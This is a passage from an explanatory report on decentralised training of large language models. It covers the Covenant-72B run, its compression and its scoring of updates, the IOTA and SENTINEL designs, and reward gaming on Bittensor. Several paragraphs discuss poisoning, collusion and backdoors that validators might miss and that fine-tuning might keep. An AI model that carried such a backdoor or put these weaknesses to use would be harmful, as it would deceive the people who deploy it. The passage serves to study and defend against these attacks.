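The same group then trained a much larger model. The group had first tested the system on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to *Checkpoint One*, an account by Templar's own team. The larger run began in September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the result, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

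Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data-centre hardware. In a round, it trained for 20 minutes and took 30 local steps before sending an update. The compression method, SparseLoCo, works as follows:

1. The client subtracts its newly trained parameters from those at the start of the round, and adds 95% of what it left unsent in earlier rounds. This is a form of error feedback.
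2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each block.
3. It stores each of these values in 2 bits and its position in 12 bits, which is enough to identify one of 4,096 places.
4. It uploads the compressed update to cloud storage, where the validator and other clients can download it.

Compression reduces a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a ratio of about 146, so an update of 288 GB shrinks to about 2 GB. Sending a full update after every local step would take about 4,400 times as much data in total. Positions take up most of the compressed data. A more efficient code could in theory store each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it added too much computing overhead.

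Communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so clients spent about 94.5% of their time training. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, spent 8.3 minutes on each exchange for a model with only 10 billion parameters. However, the 70-second average is hard to reconcile with the stated connection limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, a client would need more than two minutes to upload 2 GB and about ten minutes to download updates from 19 others. The average would make more sense if the limits applied to each of a client's eight GPUs, but the client would then have a much faster connection than most homes do.

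Gauntlet again selected at most 20 clients' updates per round. The system scaled updates relative to their median length so that no client could dominate by sending an unusually large one. Like norm clipping, this scaling does not restrict an update's direction, and it does not provide the guarantees described earlier for compression under attack.

In each round, an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates and the system used those from an average of 16.9. Unused updates were not necessarily attempts to cheat, because some failed checks or were of poor quality, and the organisers deliberately attracted more clients than they needed so that others could replace any that dropped out. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different accounts whose updates contributed to the model. They call this a lower limit on the number of participants because accounts can change hands. But one person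 can own several accounts, so the number of independent participants could be smaller.

The table compares the model with two others trained in data centres, before any of them was trained to follow instructions. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
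| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is broadly competitive with both models, but it took the lead on MMLU only after a final training phase on about 14 billion tokens of selected data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, below both. The comparison models were also old by the time Covenant-72B appeared. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was perhaps old-fashioned for 2026.

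These scores show that the system could train a useful large model with clients who joined and left freely, but not that it can withstand a determined attacker. Lidin and colleagues did not report a test with malicious clients planted in the run. Other researchers have started to study such attacks. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) covers poisoning and defences in reinforcement learning, a later stage of open training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models*, still list contribution scoring that tolerates malicious clients as future work.

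### Splitting the model among clients

Covenant-72B required every client to train the whole model, which excluded almost everyone with an ordinary computer. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each client only some of the model's layers instead. Clients with the first layers process the text and pass their results, called activations, to clients with the next layers. The last clients calculate the loss, and corrections travel back through the same chain. A central orchestrator assigns the layers and decides when clients should combine their work.

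Unlike Gauntlet, which checks whether an update is useful, IOTA checks whether a client did the prescribed calculation. A validator picks a client at random, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Clients do not know when a validator is watching. If the work matches, the client receives a fixed amount for each batch it processed, so splitting work among several accounts brings no extra reward. However, repeating the work requires a lot of computation, and clients cannot improve on the prescribed method because the validator must be able to reproduce their work.

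IOTA combines parameters by giving each pair of clients on the same layer a different section to average. Both clients do the same calculation, so a mismatch reveals a fault or cheating. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pairs. If ten clients drop out, only the 45 sections assigned to two of those ten are lost, and about 96% of the parameters survive. Collusion is harder to handle, because ten malicious clients who compared their assignments could find the 45 sections they share and agree on false values for them.

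Quinque and colleagues also designed CLASP, a contribution score that sends examples along random paths through the network and looks for clients that often appear on paths with high losses. They tested it only in a simplified simulation, which assumed that each malicious client raised the loss by 10%, and left it out of the first release. Like Gauntlet's loss score, it would probably miss a backdoor.

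Splitting a model between clients creates new opportunities for attack. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, point out that false activations from an early layer can grow as they pass through later ones, so a detector may flag an honest client further along. Their defence puts trusted verifiers between layers to compare each client's output with a running average of past outputs. A verifier that detects a fault signals later verifiers not to flag their own clients. In tests with up to 176 clients, SENTINEL consistently achieved F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. Weak attacks sometimes went undetected but had little effect on the model's loss. SENTINEL needs an initial period with only honest clients, honest operators for the first and last layers, and an honest majority at every other stage,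 none of which an open network can easily guarantee.

IOTA's developers have since reported a run with a model of about 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* describes open participation and mixed hardware as goals for later work, so the run provides evidence about communication at that scale, but not about how the system would handle unknown participants.

### What happened to the rewards

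Bittensor has not always paid participants according to the quality of their work. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied public records of 121,567 accounts on 64 subnets up to February 2025. They compared each account's rewards with its performance score and its stake (the amount of TAO it had committed to the network). For clients, the correlation between rewards and stake was typically between 0.5 and 0.8, while the correlation with performance was only 0.1 to 0.3. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake, which would let a small group control the scores.

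Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their performance measure was also based on validators' opinions rather than independent tests. The data end just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, and seven months before the Covenant-72B run began, so they do not show how well Gauntlet paid clients in that run. The concentration of stake is still relevant to Gauntlet because, in the version that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest stake chose the 15 clients whose updates counted.

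Validators can also free ride by copying another validator's scores instead of using computing power to test updates. Bittensor pays validators partly for agreeing with the majority, so a validator that copies accurately may earn as much as one that evaluates honestly.

There are few detailed public accounts of clients gaming the rewards. In IOTA's predecessor, clients trained separate models and the client with the best one received the entire reward, which Quinque and colleagues say encouraged clients to hoard models. During the Covenant-72B run, the system filtered out some updates that looked like copies, but Lidin and colleagues do not say how many.

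The organisers planned for cheating. *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an article on the community news site TAO Daily, describes a contest on the same subnet after the run. The subnet "burned", or destroyed, 95% of the coins meant for clients and gave the rest to the best client. If the organisers detected any gaming, they burned everything. This rule makes detected cheating unprofitable, but it can also punish an honest winner, because a client with no chance of winning could cheat openly to deny a rival the prize.

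In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and suspending payments to the company's subnets. Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves denied the accusation the next day, saying that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his holdings in subnets that were not running. He acknowledged that such sales affect how much a subnet receives, as any investor's would. Even by his account, clients' pay depends on large investors as well as on the quality of their work.

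TAO's price fell 15%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of the announcement. Such falls weaken deterrence because cheating clients have less to lose, while honest clients still pay for electricity and hardware in ordinary money.

Days later, Steeves replaced Gauntlet on the subnet with a contest called Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), challengers submit whole models, validators test them on 10,000 samples, and the challenger whose model has the lowest loss earns the entire reward until another model beats it. Steeves said he had written the original version of the old mechanism, and that it was too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. The new contest gives clients more freedom, but it brings back the winner-takes-all payment that had encouraged hoarding. A single attacker could also do more harm, because the winner supplies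 the whole model instead of a fifteenth or a twentieth of one update. A challenger who could predict the samples could train on them, much as clients gamed the public score in Kim and colleagues' experiment. According to the model card for Teutonic's first model, nobody had yet independently reproduced its benchmark results.

### Why the design does not carry over to private data

Hospitals or phone users could adopt the local steps and the compression, though neither has been tested at this scale on very different data. Gauntlet's scoring would need major changes, because the validator must read the data a client was supposed to train on to run the assigned-data test. With private records, that would defeat the purpose of federated learning. If each hospital instead reported its own result, it could falsely claim to have passed.

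The loss score would also undervalue unusual clients. Suppose 2% of the validator's examples concern a rare disease. A specialist hospital's update lowers the loss on those examples by 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, so its loss score is 0.001. An ordinary hospital's update lowers the loss by 0.002 on every example and scores 0.002. The specialist's update lowers the loss on the rare disease 25 times as much, yet it always ranks below the ordinary hospital's. If enough ordinary hospitals take part, the system never uses the specialist's update. Covenant-72B largely avoided this problem because its clients all trained on portions of the same public text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that scaling updates to a common length also relies on this similarity.

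Public updates would also expose private data, and hiding them would require very large uploads for a model this size. Without compression, RoFL's 48-fold increase in upload size would turn a 288 GB update into almost 14 TB per client in every round.

Personalised models would also make it harder to score updates fairly. In an early version of Gauntlet, clients' models could drift apart, and Lidin and colleagues found that validators then struggled to distinguish poor updates from differences between models. They concluded that keeping every client on the same model was critical to fair scoring.

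Organisations with private data could still download an openly trained model and fine-tune it on their own records, which would keep those records out of the open network. But they would inherit any backdoor the validators missed, and fine-tuning might not remove it.
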